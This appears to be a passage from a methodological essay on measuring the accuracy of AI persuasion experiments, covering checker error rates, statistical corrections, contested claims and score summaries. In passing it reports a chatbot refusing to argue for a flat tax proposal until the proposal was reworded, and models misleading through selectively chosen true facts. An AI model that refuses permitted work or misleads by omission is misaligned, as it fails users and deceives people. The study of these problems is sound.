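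Besides making a real difference look smaller, the checker can create a difference where none exists. Suppose that 10 percent of claims are false under both prompts, but the claims under the information prompt are more obscure. The checker often finds no evidence for them, so it flags 15 percent of the true ones instead of 5 percent. Out of 1,000 claims under the information prompt, it flags 80 false ones and 135 true ones, and reports an inaccuracy of 21.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the storytelling prompt. The prompts appear to differ by 9 percentage points although they are equally accurate. The checker's overall agreement with the truth is still 89 percent, so an ordinary validation could miss the problem.

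Obscure claims can also make the gap between prompts look too small, because false ones are harder to disprove. If the information prompt produces 30 percent false claims but the checker detects only half of them, and false alarms stay at 5 percent, it labels 18.5 percent of claims false. The measured gap is then about 6 points, although the true gap is 20. Without measuring the checker's error rates under each prompt, you can't tell whether a reported tradeoff is too large or too small.

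False alarms alone probably don't explain some of the larger reported gaps. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 62 percent of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78 percent under the other prompts. If true accuracy were equal and the detection rate were 80 percent in both cases, the false-alarm rate would have to rise from 5 percent under the other prompts to about 26 percent under the information prompt to produce this gap. A smaller rise could still account for part of it.

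### Correcting the reported figure

A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards from the reported inaccuracy to the true one. The reported share of inaccurate claims is

reported = detection rate × true + false-alarm rate × (1 − true)

and solving for the true share gives

true = (reported − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for model judges, in terms of accuracy instead of inaccuracy. For the storytelling prompt, the formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10 percent, which is correct. For the information prompt with more obscure claims, (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15) also gives 10 percent, so the formula removes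 the false gap between the two prompts.

This correction only works with each prompt's own error rates. If the researcher measures them under the storytelling prompt and uses them for both, the second calculation becomes (21.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 22 percent. The correction then widens the false gap from 9 points to 12.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often. A model judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the judge's scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using one set of error rates for both models, widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. The case is extreme because the judge was barely better than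 guessing on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. A checker that can search for evidence should do better on political claims, so the distortion would normally be smaller.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing error rates. They show that the formula stays unbiased even if the mix of true and false claims differs between the test sample and the main data, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a claim is true. That condition might hold for a set of similar exam answers, but it is hard to defend for persuasive messages, where one prompt calls for little-known statistics and another for a personal story.

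*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that does not need the error rates. It combines a small random sample of human ratings with a large number of model ratings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works. In its simplest form, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets it out, the estimate is the model's average plus a correction for its bias:

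estimate = model's average over the large set + (human average − model's average) on the human-rated sample

Suppose a checker gives 10,000 claims an average score of 77. People rate 200 other claims, chosen at random from the same conversations, and give them an average of 82, while the checker gives those 200 an average of 76. The checker's scores are therefore about 6 points too low, and the corrected average is 83. The method works on scores from 0 to 100 or on yes-or-no verdicts. The human-rated claims must come from the same population as the rest, so a sample from one prompt can't correct the average for another.

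If the checker is poor, its ratings add noise, and the result can be less precise than the human ratings alone. A later version avoids this by multiplying the checker's ratings by a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula as

estimate = λ × (model's average over the large set) + (human average − λ × model's average) on the human-rated sample

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the checker is biased. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a way to choose λ automatically based on how good the model's ratings are.

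The methods differ a good deal in precision. The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error for the example in which both prompts produce 10 percent false claims, with 200 randomly chosen human-rated claims per prompt and a very large number of automated ratings.

| Method | Storytelling (5% false alarms) | Information (15% false alarms) | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
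| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±4.5 | ±7.7 | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.5 | ±5.2 | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.0 | ±3.7 | ±4.8 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen formula does worse than ignoring the checker. It divides by J, which magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates, and it doesn't use the number of false claims people found in the random sample. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ is the most precise. In Fiedler's biology test, it was also the only method that got the direction of the difference right, though it estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points when the true lead was under 5. Prediction-powered inference is the better default for a persuasion study that can have people rate a random sample from each condition.

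None of these methods can correct the people's own mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state that they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that someone has already resolved any disagreements. If both professionals overlook the same outdated source, the corrected figure will include their mistake.

### A validation that supports comparisons

A better validation has people rate claims from each of the groups a study compares. If the main result is that the information prompt lowers accuracy, people need to rate claims from that prompt and from the others. Similarly, they need to rate claims from both models if the main result is that a newer model is less accurate than an older one.

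Within each condition, researchers can sample claims according to the checker's verdict. Take the example again, with 10,000 claims per prompt. Professionals rate 100 of the claims that the checker flagged and 200 that it passed. Suppose they find the following:

| | Storytelling prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the checker flagged | 1,250 | 2,150 |
| False among 100 flagged claims | 64 | 37 |
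| False among 200 passed claims | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated false claims, of 10,000 | 1,019 | 992 |
| Detection rate | 79% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Inaccuracy according to the checker | 12.5% | 21.5% |
| Corrected inaccuracy | 10.2% | 9.9% |

For the storytelling prompt, 64 percent of the 1,250 flagged claims is 800, and 2.5 percent of the 8,750 passed claims is 219, for a total of 1,019 false claims. The checker flagged 800 of these, a detection rate of 79 percent. The researcher has to scale up to all the claims before calculating the error rates, because flagged claims make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full data. In the raw sample, the checker flagged 64 of 69 false claims, which would put the detection rate too high, at 93 percent.

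The corrected difference between the prompts is about zero, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so this sample is large enough to show that the 9-point gap is false. The margin assumes that the claims are independent, so they are best taken from different conversations. Most of the ratings should go to passed claims, because missed errors are rare and hard to find. If people check 300 passed claims and find no errors, up to about 1 percent of passed claims could still be false.

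The professionals should rate claims blind to the checker's score, explanation and links, and to the model and prompt that produced each claim. They should see claims from all conditions in random order. Lin and colleagues' lay raters saw each verdict before judging it, so their agreement is weak evidence. The professionals need the surrounding message and the date of the conversation, or they may rate a different claim from the one the model made. At least two people should rate each claim independently.

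When an expert reviews the claims on which people and the checker disagreed, the expert should also receive some claims on which they agreed, without being told which verdict came from whom. Reviewing just the disagreements can only move the results in the checker's favor, because nobody re-examines the claims that both got wrong.

Researchers who adjust the prompt until the checker matches human ratings need new claims for the final test, since some of the improvement may be specific to the claims used to adjust it. *The AI's Poker Face* also used a second coder on the test set, to guard against fitting the judge to one person's habits. The judge's average agreement was 90.1 percent with the second coder and 92.1 percent with the first.

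Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for every model compared, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they differ. A persuasion study should do the same for every prompt, and publish the counts behind the rates so that others can try a different correction. It should also report the average difference between the human and automated scores, which a correlation does not show.

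At ten minutes per claim, two professionals would need 200 hours between them to rate the 600 claims in the example. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had 19 models and eight prompts, but not every combination needs to be validated. Most of the argument for a tradeoff depends on two or three comparisons, and only those need checking by hand. The 2026 study would take less work still, because the checker gave only 545 of its claims a score of 50 or below. One professional could recheck all of those in about 91 hours and 300 of the claims that passed in another 50.

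## Contested, unverifiable and misleading claims

Having a professional recheck a sample by hand only works if each claim has a correct verdict. Many claims in persuasive messages don't have one, at least at the time of the check. Researchers can exclude these claims, report them separately, score them 50, or count them as inaccurate.

This choice can create or remove a difference between two prompts. Suppose professionals check 100 claims from each prompt. Under the storytelling prompt, 85 are accurate, 10 are inaccurate and 5 are unsettled. Under the information prompt, which produces more obscure claims, 72 are accurate, 8 are inaccurate and 20 are unsettled. To keep the averages simple, accurate claims score 100 and inaccurate ones score 0.

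| Treatment of unsettled claims | Storytelling prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 89.5% accurate | 90% accurate |
| Own category | 10% inaccurate, 5% unsettled | 8% inaccurate, 20% unsettled |
| Scored 50, average score | 87.5 | 82 |
| Scored 50, accuracy rate | 85% | 72% |
| Counted as inaccurate | 85% | 72% |

Depending on how unsettled claims are counted, messages from the information prompt are either slightly more accurate than those from the storytelling prompt or 13 points less accurate. Scoring unsettled claims 50 doesn't avoid the problem, because the usual cut-off counts a score of 50 as inaccurate. Reporting them as a separate category is the safest default, since readers can then work out the figures under the other rules. Whether an unsettled claim should also count against the model depends on why it is unsettled.

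### Why some claims are hard to settle

Lin and colleagues' judge gave accuracy scores to forecasts, which nobody can check before the events they describe. One pro-Trump passage suggested that his emphasis on economic growth could lead to policies that help businesses develop cleaner technology. The judge gave it 20 because Trump's administration had rolled back environmental rules. A pro-Harris passage warned that repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, would "inevitably" leave many Americans without vital protections, and the judge gave it 90. The second forecast has better evidence behind it, but in both cases the judge was rating plausibility rather than accuracy.

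Evaluators should exclude forecasts from the accuracy rate and report how many there were. Counting them as inaccurate would penalize any model that argues about policy, since the case for a policy is mostly about what it will do. Scoring them 50 would lower the average for policy arguments more than for arguments about a candidate's past. But a claim that reports someone else's forecast, such as "The Congressional Budget Office expects the deficit to grow," can be checked now.

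Claims about a policy's effects usually combine an event with an explanation of it. The judge marked down the claim that Trump's tax reforms led to strong growth, because growth had begun earlier. Yet it gave a score of 100 to a passage saying that Trump's policies "have led to severe restrictions" on abortion in states like Arizona. Trump did appoint three of the justices who overturned the constitutional right to abortion, but state courts and legislatures also contributed to the restrictions. A researcher can score the event (the economy grew) and put the explanation in a separate category unless strong studies support it. Excluding every causal claim would go too far, because some, such as "measles vaccines prevent measles", are as well established as any fact.

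Experts disagree on some questions. Economists have argued for decades about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and the answer seems to depend on the size of the increase and the place. If a study counts contested claims as inaccurate, it lowers the accuracy scores of messages on both sides, even though at least one side may be right. Excluding these claims treats both sides equally but hides how much of the argument depended on them. A score of 50 out of 100 also treats them equally, but it suggests that each claim is half true. A label such as "conflicting evidence" is more informative.

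An automated checker may miss a disagreement if its search returns only one side. Human fact-checkers can make the same mistake. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that FactCheck.org relied on one economist's remark and vague references to other experts when it called Trump's case for tariffs on European goods misleading. Expert opinion is evidence, so the commentary is too harsh in dismissing this as an appeal to authority, but one economist's view can't show that economists agree.

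The same commentary objects to verdicts of "no evidence", because no person or AI can search everything. This is true, but a failed search means more for some claims than for others. If f is the share of such claims that are false, and m is the chance that a search misses the evidence for a true one, then

probability that the claim is false = f / (f + (1 − f)m)

assuming that a search never finds support for a false claim. Suppose a fifth of the polls that a model cites don't exist. A search would rarely miss a real national poll, so with m at 5 percent, a poll that nobody can find is 83 percent likely to be invented. A survey of drivers in a small town might never have reached the web. With m at 80 percent, the probability is only 24 percent. It's reasonable to count the missing national poll as inaccurate and to leave the local survey in a separate category.

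A claim that was once true can be judged correctly if the checker knows when it was made and what tense it uses. "Harris supports Medicare for All" was inaccurate by the time of the 2024 conversations, and the judge flagged it. The judge did not flag the statement that Arizona's 160-year-old abortion ban "was reinstated". The state's Supreme Court had revived the ban in April 2024, but the legislature repealed it within a month, well before the experiment began. Outdated claims in the present tense should count as inaccurate, since excluding them would hide the error and scoring them 50 would count only half of it. Ideally they should also have their own label, because a model that relies on old training data may only need a search engine to correct them.

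The Arizona statement is arguably accurate because it is in the past tense, but like many one-sided claims, it misleads by omission. Excluding such claims from an accuracy score removes true statements from the count, and marking them inaccurate makes it look as if the model invented something. It's better to score the words as accurate and record the omission separately.

### "Half true" and "cannot tell" on one scale

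A score from 0 to 100 has to express both how true a claim is and how much the judge knows about it. A judge might reasonably give 50 to Trump's claim about environmental awards, which PolitiFact rated "half true", and also to the claim that most Calderby drivers would switch to a free bus, because no survey exists.

The evidence on the awards claim is good, and more searching would probably not change its score. A survey of Calderby's drivers could move the other claim's score close to 0 or 100. This difference matters more in large samples. A thousand half-true claims and a thousand claims that nobody can settle would both average 50, but every claim in the first set is partly false, while the second might contain 900 true claims or 900 false ones.

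Unverifiable text doesn't reliably score 50, the middle of the scale. Lin and colleagues' judge gave 0 to praise of Harris that it labeled "difficult to assess". An average can therefore include unverifiable text scored at the bottom of the scale as well as in the middle, and only the judge's explanations show which scores reflect uncertainty.

Computer scientists who build fact-checking systems often use labels instead. FEVER, a 2018 dataset that many of them have used for training and testing, labels claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". AVeriTeC, a 2023 dataset of real claims that journalists had checked, adds a single label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, which covers both contested and one-sided claims.

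When Lin and colleagues tested their checker on news articles, they grouped the professionals' "can't tell" verdicts with "false" and "misleading". A checker would therefore do better on this test if it gave low scores to articles the professionals couldn't judge. The grouping hardly affected the result if "can't tell" verdicts were rare, as they may have been for news articles. It would matter more in a test on obscure claims from an AI.

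A checker can overuse the "not enough evidence" label to avoid difficult claims. Suppose one checker settles 95 percent of a model's claims and finds 85 percent of those accurate, while another settles only 60 percent and finds 95 percent of those accurate. The model looks more accurate under the second checker, perhaps only because that checker left the difficult claims unsettled. A study should report the share of claims its checker settled, and professionals should recheck some of the rest to see whether evidence was available.

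Researchers who need scores from 0 to 100 can still prompt the model to first judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, is mixed or is missing, and then to give a score only when the evidence is sufficient.

### The dispute over ambiguous facts

Some political scientists doubt that fact-checkers should rate many political claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checkers for treating a statement with several facts as a single fact, and for rating predictions of events that had not happened. They argued that both habits depend on an unstated assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. Under that assumption, a politician who contradicts a fact-checker must be lying to some degree.

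Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that critics of fact-checking had taken their examples from several outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalized too far without measuring how common the problems were. Amazeen's own study found that fact-checks were highly consistent with each other, whereas arbitrary verdicts should often differ between organizations.

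In the rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. Uscinski also objected that the reply ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about the causes of political, social and economic events.

Uscinski is right that agreement alone can't rule out a shared bias, but how plausible that bias is depends on the claim. When two organizations both report that congressional salaries have not risen, the salary record explains their agreement better than their politics does. Lee and colleagues' finding of a single real contradiction among 749 matching claims is therefore decent evidence of accuracy on claims that can be checked against a record. It is much weaker evidence for claims about who deserves credit for economic growth, because no document settles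 them and two checkers with similar views could easily make the same judgment. The objection about forecasts is stronger still, because fact-checkers who agree about next year's unemployment rate are still guessing.

Claim extraction addresses part of the original criticism by splitting statements that contain several facts before anyone rates them. The rest of the criticism still applies unless the extractor also removes or labels forecasts and disputed explanations.

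Amazeen (2024), in *The promise and pitfalls of fact-checking in 2022*, again cites studies that found high consistency when organizations checked the same claims, but accepts that some fact-checks are bad and that checkable facts can be hard to find when a statement also contains opinion. The article describes research by Tsang, Feng and Lee that compared professional fact-checkers with partisan ones. The partisans more often called a claim wrong because of its framing, context or argument rather than a factual error. Some of the Perplexity model's explanations look similar. The model took points off one pro-Trump passage for a "biased selection of facts" and off another for presenting "a one-sided view".

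Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, extend the criticism from journalists to researchers. They warn that a finding about "misinformation" may really be about ideas the researchers dislike, and suggest more modest descriptions, such as "disputed by fact-checkers". A persuasion study could follow this advice by reporting that a named fact-checker rated 20 percent of claims inaccurate, rather than that 20 percent were false.

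People can believe a claim that is easy to disprove because they haven't checked it. A Calderby resident who has never seen the council's accounts could well believe the wrong figure for bus fares. The argument that nobody would believe an unambiguously false claim is therefore too strong.

Suomalainen, Nykanen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-checking in journalism*, tested these criticisms against different parts of a fact-checker's work, including the treatment of cause and effect. They conclude that fact-checking can have a sound basis if fact-checkers openly acknowledge its subjective parts, and warn that AI systems may reproduce human bias. An automated checker makes those subjective parts easy to overlook, because a score of 25 could reflect either a wrong date or an objection to the argument.

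### True claims that mislead

The American Press Institute reminds fact-checkers that a number can be correct and still mislead. In a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine content on Facebook, Allen, Watts and Rand found that misleading truths can do more damage overall than falsehoods. They used survey experiments to estimate how different stories changed people's willingness to get vaccinated, then combined these estimates with the number of people who had seen each of about 13,000 links.

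Per view, stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness to get vaccinated more than unflagged stories that encouraged doubt, such as accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination. But few people saw the flagged stories, while huge numbers saw the unflagged ones. The researchers estimated that the unflagged stories had 46 times the total effect. That estimate assumes that results from a survey apply to people scrolling through Facebook. Even if it is several times too high, measuring only false claims would have missed most of the harm.

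In Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, David Rand warns that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead by omission. An AI instructed to argue for one side may pick the true facts that help its case, and a claim-by-claim accuracy score would not measure what it left out.

Every persuasive message leaves something out, so without a clear definition of "misleading", the judge will mark down any argument that seems one-sided. Uscinski and colleagues ask researchers to define the term and to demonstrate that the information misleads people. They add that the researchers themselves have presumably not been misled. That doesn't show that the content is harmless, since the researchers had time to look up what was missing. But the request for a demonstration is fair, and an experiment could test whether the content misleads people.

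A message might mention three deaths after vaccination but not that ten million people received the vaccine. To test whether it misleads people, researchers can show the message to one group, show it with the missing number to a second, and show neither version to a control group. Everyone then estimates the risk of death. If the first group's estimates are much further from the truth than the control group's, the message misled people. If adding the number corrects the estimates, the omission caused the error. The researchers can also ask about support for vaccination to see how much of the persuasive effect depended on the omission.

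This is too slow for thousands of messages, but researchers have begun to develop automated measures. *Beyond Precision* measures which relevant facts a text leaves out. A persuasion study using this method would first need a list of relevant facts, perhaps drawn from a neutral parliamentary briefing on each policy. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) sorts model output into four types: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. In political contexts, weasel words were the most common type. An accuracy score would miss most weasel words, because a claim like "some experts believe" is nearly always true.

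Such labels depend on judgment even more than accuracy scores do, so they need their own validation. Until then, they should be reported separately from the accuracy rate. Otherwise, a fall in the combined figure could mean that a model invented more facts or only that it argued more selectively.

### The partisan gap in the US election study

The pro-Trump AI in Lin and colleagues' experiment scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI. Nearly every problem in this section could have contributed to that number. The direction of the gap was consistent, but its size was not:

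| Messages | How much lower the AI for the right-leaning candidate scored |
|---|---|
| US, whole experiment | 22.5 points |
| US, first message | about 35 |
| US, fourth message | about 9 |
| US, opening messages by 12 other models | 49 |
| Poland, standard prompt | 6 |
| Canada, standard prompt | 2 |

The pro-Trump AI's accuracy score rose from about 53 in the first message to 83 in the fourth, while the pro-Harris AI's rose from 88 to 92. These figures come from a regression in Lin and colleagues' supplement, which assumes a steady change from one message to the next. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that claims for right-leaning candidates were "substantially more inaccurate" across countries. That description is fair for the US result but not for the 2-point difference in Canada.

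One explanation is that the models really did write more false claims for Trump. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this could come from imbalances in what the models "know". Gordon Pennycook, a senior author of the study, told Waldron that the gap mirrors a frequent finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. Models learn from text that people write, so they could have picked up more false claims from one side. A model could also use a claim that it would label false if asked directly, because it was instructed to persuade. Asking the model about the same claims in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues do to measure honesty, would help to separate these two causes.

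The persuading system could also search the web, so it might have repeated claims from campaign websites. This is less likely to be the main cause because the 12 other models had a larger gap than the system's own opening messages did. Those 12 were ordinary language models, which normally answer from training unless connected to a search engine. False claims in the models' training data remain a possible source.

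Bias in the checker is harder to dismiss. In the supplement's examples, the judge was stricter with Trump's forecast than with Harris's and stricter about credit for economic growth than about blame for abortion bans, and it did not mention the repeal of Arizona's ban. However, these are selected passages, and the judge was sometimes unfair to Harris too. It gave a score of 44 to a passage saying that Harris had announced $20 billion for community climate projects, on the grounds that this was not part of the campaign's policies. But she had announced the money as vice president in April 2024.

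The small gap in Canada suggests that the judge doesn't mark down everything right-leaning. Its scores for the AIs arguing for and against legalizing psychedelics in Massachusetts also didn't differ significantly, although that issue divides the parties less cleanly than a presidential election does. The judge could still be harsher about Trump in particular, because much of what it finds online is critical of him.

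The judge may also have scored opinions as if they were false. This would matter most in conversations about character, and the gap in the first message was larger there, at about 38 points compared with 31 for policy. Opinions about character can therefore explain only a modest part of the gap, though policy messages also contain opinions.

In the Canadian experiment, some participants talked to an AI instructed to keep things general and avoid specific facts. A referee in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked what an "unspecific fact" would look like. Under this instruction, the gap grew from about 2 points to 7, and scores fell on average. If false factual claims had caused the gap, it should have shrunk when the AI made fewer factual claims. The increase and the lower scores suggest that the judge was marking down vague praise, and more so for the Conservative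 candidate. But in Poland the same instruction did not significantly change the gap, so the Canadian result may not be typical.

Lin and colleagues defend their finding with the 12 other models, the professional ratings of news articles, and the politically balanced crowd. None of these rules out a bias about the two candidates. A Perplexity model judged the other models too, the news articles didn't test how that model treats praise of Trump and Harris, and the crowd saw the model's verdicts first.

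The pro-Trump AI probably did make more inaccurate claims, since the gap was large even on policy and the same pattern appeared with every model. The 22.5 points are a poor estimate of how many more, because they also include opinion, omission and possibly bias. These tests would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The models wrote more false claims for Trump | Professionals with different politics rate extracted claims without seeing the judge's scores | They find a clear gap too |
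| The persuader repeated unreliable web pages | The same model writes with search on and with search off | The gap is larger with search on |
| The judge is biased against Trump | Swap the candidates' names in passages of pure praise | The same words score lower with Trump's name |
| The judge scores opinion as false | Remove opinion and rescore only the checkable claims | The gap shrinks |

The name swap is the cheapest of these tests and needs no human fact-checkers. A passage of pure praise contains nothing to check, so a fair judge should treat it the same after the names are swapped. The test works only for such passages, because swapping names can make a true factual claim false.

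## Turning claim scores into an accuracy figure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that 95.7 percent of their chatbot's claims were accurate. They could have reported 97.9 or 70.0 percent from the same 12,681 scores by summarizing them differently.

| Summary of the same scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that scored above 50 | 95.7% |
| Claims that scored 50 or above | 97.9% |
| Claims that scored above 50, after dropping those at exactly 50 | 97.9% |
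| Claims that scored 90 or above | 70.0% |
| Average score | 90.3 |
| Share of claims above 50 in each conversation, averaged over conversations | 96.2% |
| Conversations in which every claim scored above 50 | 74.7% |

### Average score or share above a cut-off

The average score of 90.3 is 9.7 points below the maximum of 100. The 545 claims that scored 50 or below account for only about 3 of those points. The rest come from claims that count as accurate under the usual cut-off but scored below 100, such as 95 or 80.

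An average score can fall because a model made more false claims or because the judge scored true ones slightly lower. Scoring ten claims at 80 instead of 100 lowers the average as much as scoring two claims at 0 instead of 100. The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. If every claim by one model scores 60, and another model's claims are split evenly between 100 and 20, both models average 60. With a cut-off of 50, the first model's accuracy rate is 100 percent and the second's is 50 percent.

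The accuracy rate is easier to interpret than the average score, and it doesn't depend on whether the judge usually gives a true claim 85 or 95. But it does depend on the cut-off, so the average is a useful check. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their 2025 analysis both ways and reached substantively the same conclusions. If one prompt is more accurate than another by one measure but less accurate by the other, a researcher needs to look at the full distribution of scores.

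### Where the cut-off lies

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, it makes almost no difference whether the cut-off is 25 or 45, because only 12 claims scored between 21 and 49. The choice matters a lot at 50 and above:

| Score | Number of claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 241 | 1.9% |
| 1 to 20 | 8 | 0.1% |
| 21 to 49 | 12 | 0.1% |
| Exactly 50 | 284 | 2.2% |
| 51 to 89 | about 3,260 | 25.7% |
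| 90 to 100 | about 8,880 | 70.0% |

More than half of the claims that count as inaccurate scored exactly 50, which may mean only that the judge couldn't tell whether they were accurate. Counting them as accurate, or dropping them, raises the accuracy rate by only 2 percentage points but halves the inaccuracy rate, from 4.3 to 2.1 percent. Anyone who reports that one model makes "twice as many" inaccurate claims as another should check that the difference doesn't come only from how each study treated scores of 50.

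A quarter of the claims scored between 51 and 89, but the judge's prompt defined only 0 and 100, so the meaning of those scores is unclear. An 80 might mark a true claim with a missing qualification, or a figure that is slightly wrong. A cut-off of 90 fails all of these claims, which seems too strict for most purposes, while a cut-off of 50 passes them all, including any the judge rated as barely more right than wrong.

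The choice of cut-off can change which model looks more accurate. Suppose 70 percent of one model's claims score 95, 26 percent score 60 and 4 percent score 0, while 90 percent of another model's claims score 95 and 10 percent score 0. A cut-off of 50 gives accuracy figures of 96 percent for the first model and 90 percent for the second. A cut-off of 90 lowers the first model's figure to 70 percent and leaves the second's at 90 percent. Which result is more meaningful depends on what is wrong with the claims that scored 60.

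Professional fact-checkers can help researchers choose the cut-off by rating a sample of claims from each part of the scale. If they find that most claims scored between 51 and 69 are wrong, the cut-off should be 70. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they compare conditions, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they hoped for. Using 50 because earlier studies did is reasonable if researchers also report the rate at one or two other cut-offs.

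### Weighting by claim or by conversation

Pooling all claims gives the chance that a randomly chosen claim is accurate. Averaging the rates of the conversations gives the share of accurate claims that the average participant met. If conversation *i* contains nᵢ claims and a share pᵢ of them is accurate, then

pooled rate = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

average of conversations = Σ pᵢ / (number of conversations)

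and the difference between them is

pooled rate − average of conversations = cov(n, p) / (average n)

The covariance, cov(n, p), is negative when conversations with more claims tend to be less accurate. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the pooled accuracy rate is 95.7 percent and the average of the per-conversation rates is 96.2 percent, so conversations with more claims tended to be slightly less accurate.

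The gap may be larger in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 19 percent of claims were inaccurate overall, but give an average of 16.0 percent when comparing ordinary conversations with the most persuasive ones. To estimate each model's accuracy, they calculated a share for each conversation and averaged the shares. If they did the same for the 16.0 percent but pooled the claims for the 19 percent, weighting could explain much of the difference. A reader who compares one of these figures with one calculated the other way in a different study could mistake the effect of weighting for a difference between models.

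Averaging over conversations suits a persuasion study, because the persuasive effect is also an average over people. But a conversation with a single claim, which can only score 0 or 100 percent, then counts as much as a conversation with 25 claims. Pooling the claims avoids this but gives more weight to participants who kept the conversation going. Either method will do when the two figures are close, as they were in the 2026 study.

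A researcher can also report how many conversations contain at least one inaccurate claim. In the 2026 study, 367 of the 1,448 conversations with claims, or about a quarter, had at least one claim that scored 50 or below. This sounds much worse than an accuracy rate of 95.7 percent, although both figures describe the same scores. The share of conversations also depends heavily on how many claims each one contains. If each claim independently has a 4.3 percent chance of scoring 50 or below, the chance of at least one such claim is 33 percent in a conversation with 9 claims and 62 percent in one with 22. The figure is useful for describing listeners' exposure to inaccurate claims, but it is a poor way to compare the reliability of models that make different numbers of claims per conversation.

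### Conversations without claims

A conversation without claims has no accuracy rate, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Hackenburg and colleagues leave such conversations out, as do Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. This hardly affects the result in the 2026 study, where only 52 of 1,500 conversations had no claims. Counting all 52 as fully accurate would raise the average accuracy across conversations from 96.2 to 96.3 percent.

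It matters much more when prompts differ in how many claims they produce. In one part of the 2025 experiments, the information prompt produced an average of 7.98 claims per conversation, while a "deep canvassing" prompt, which told the model to ask about people's views before arguing, produced 0.88. If claims were spread randomly across conversations, almost every information conversation would contain at least one, but about 41 percent of the deep canvassing conversations would contain none. The real figure for deep canvassing was probably higher, because the number of claims varied more between conversations than it would by chance.

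The accuracy rate for deep canvassing describes only the conversations in which the model made claims. These conversations may be unusual, perhaps because the participant asked for evidence or the issue had well-known statistics. Researchers assign prompts at random so that the groups are comparable, but after excluding conversations without claims, they are comparing nearly everyone in one group with a selected part of the other.

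Suppose 100 people talk to a model under each of two prompts:

| | Listening prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without claims | 60 | 0 |
| Claims in each other conversation | 1 | 8 |
| Total claims | 40 | 800 |
| Inaccurate claims | 8 | 160 |
| Accuracy rate without the empty conversations | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy rate if empty conversations count as 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Inaccurate claims per person | 0.08 | 1.6 |

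The prompts are equally accurate by the usual method, even though people under the information prompt heard 20 times as many inaccurate claims. Counting conversations with no claims as fully accurate makes the listening prompt look better, but it gives the model credit for claims it never made. It is clearer to leave these conversations out of the accuracy rate, report how many there were for each prompt, and count them as zero when calculating inaccurate claims per person.

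The number of conversations with no claims to check also depends on the extraction method. *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that 18 to 51 percent contained factual statements that needed checking, depending on the method. A study that excluded the rest could have dropped 49 to 82 percent of the conversations.

In a small manual check, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found factual claims in 12 of 50 chatbot responses and at least one error in 9 of those 12. That is 75 percent of the responses with claims, or 18 percent of all responses. Most of those conversations were about things like recipes and travel tips, so the 18 percent figure better reflects how often users met an error, while the 75 percent figure better reflects how far they could trust the chatbot's facts.

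Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals. In five conversations, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot declined to argue for the policy and offered a neutral comparison instead. Claims in such a comparison are not part of a persuasive message and may well be more accurate. Five conversations can't have changed the result much, but when the researchers tested the chatbot before the experiment, it refused to argue for one version of a flat tax proposal in 5 of 10 attempts, until they reworded the proposal. If a model refuses that often in the experiment itself, researchers should report its accuracy with and without the refusals.

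### Rate or count

An accuracy rate doesn't show how much inaccurate information people received. In the 2025 experiments, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalization would be. They examined the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, which moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 points on average.

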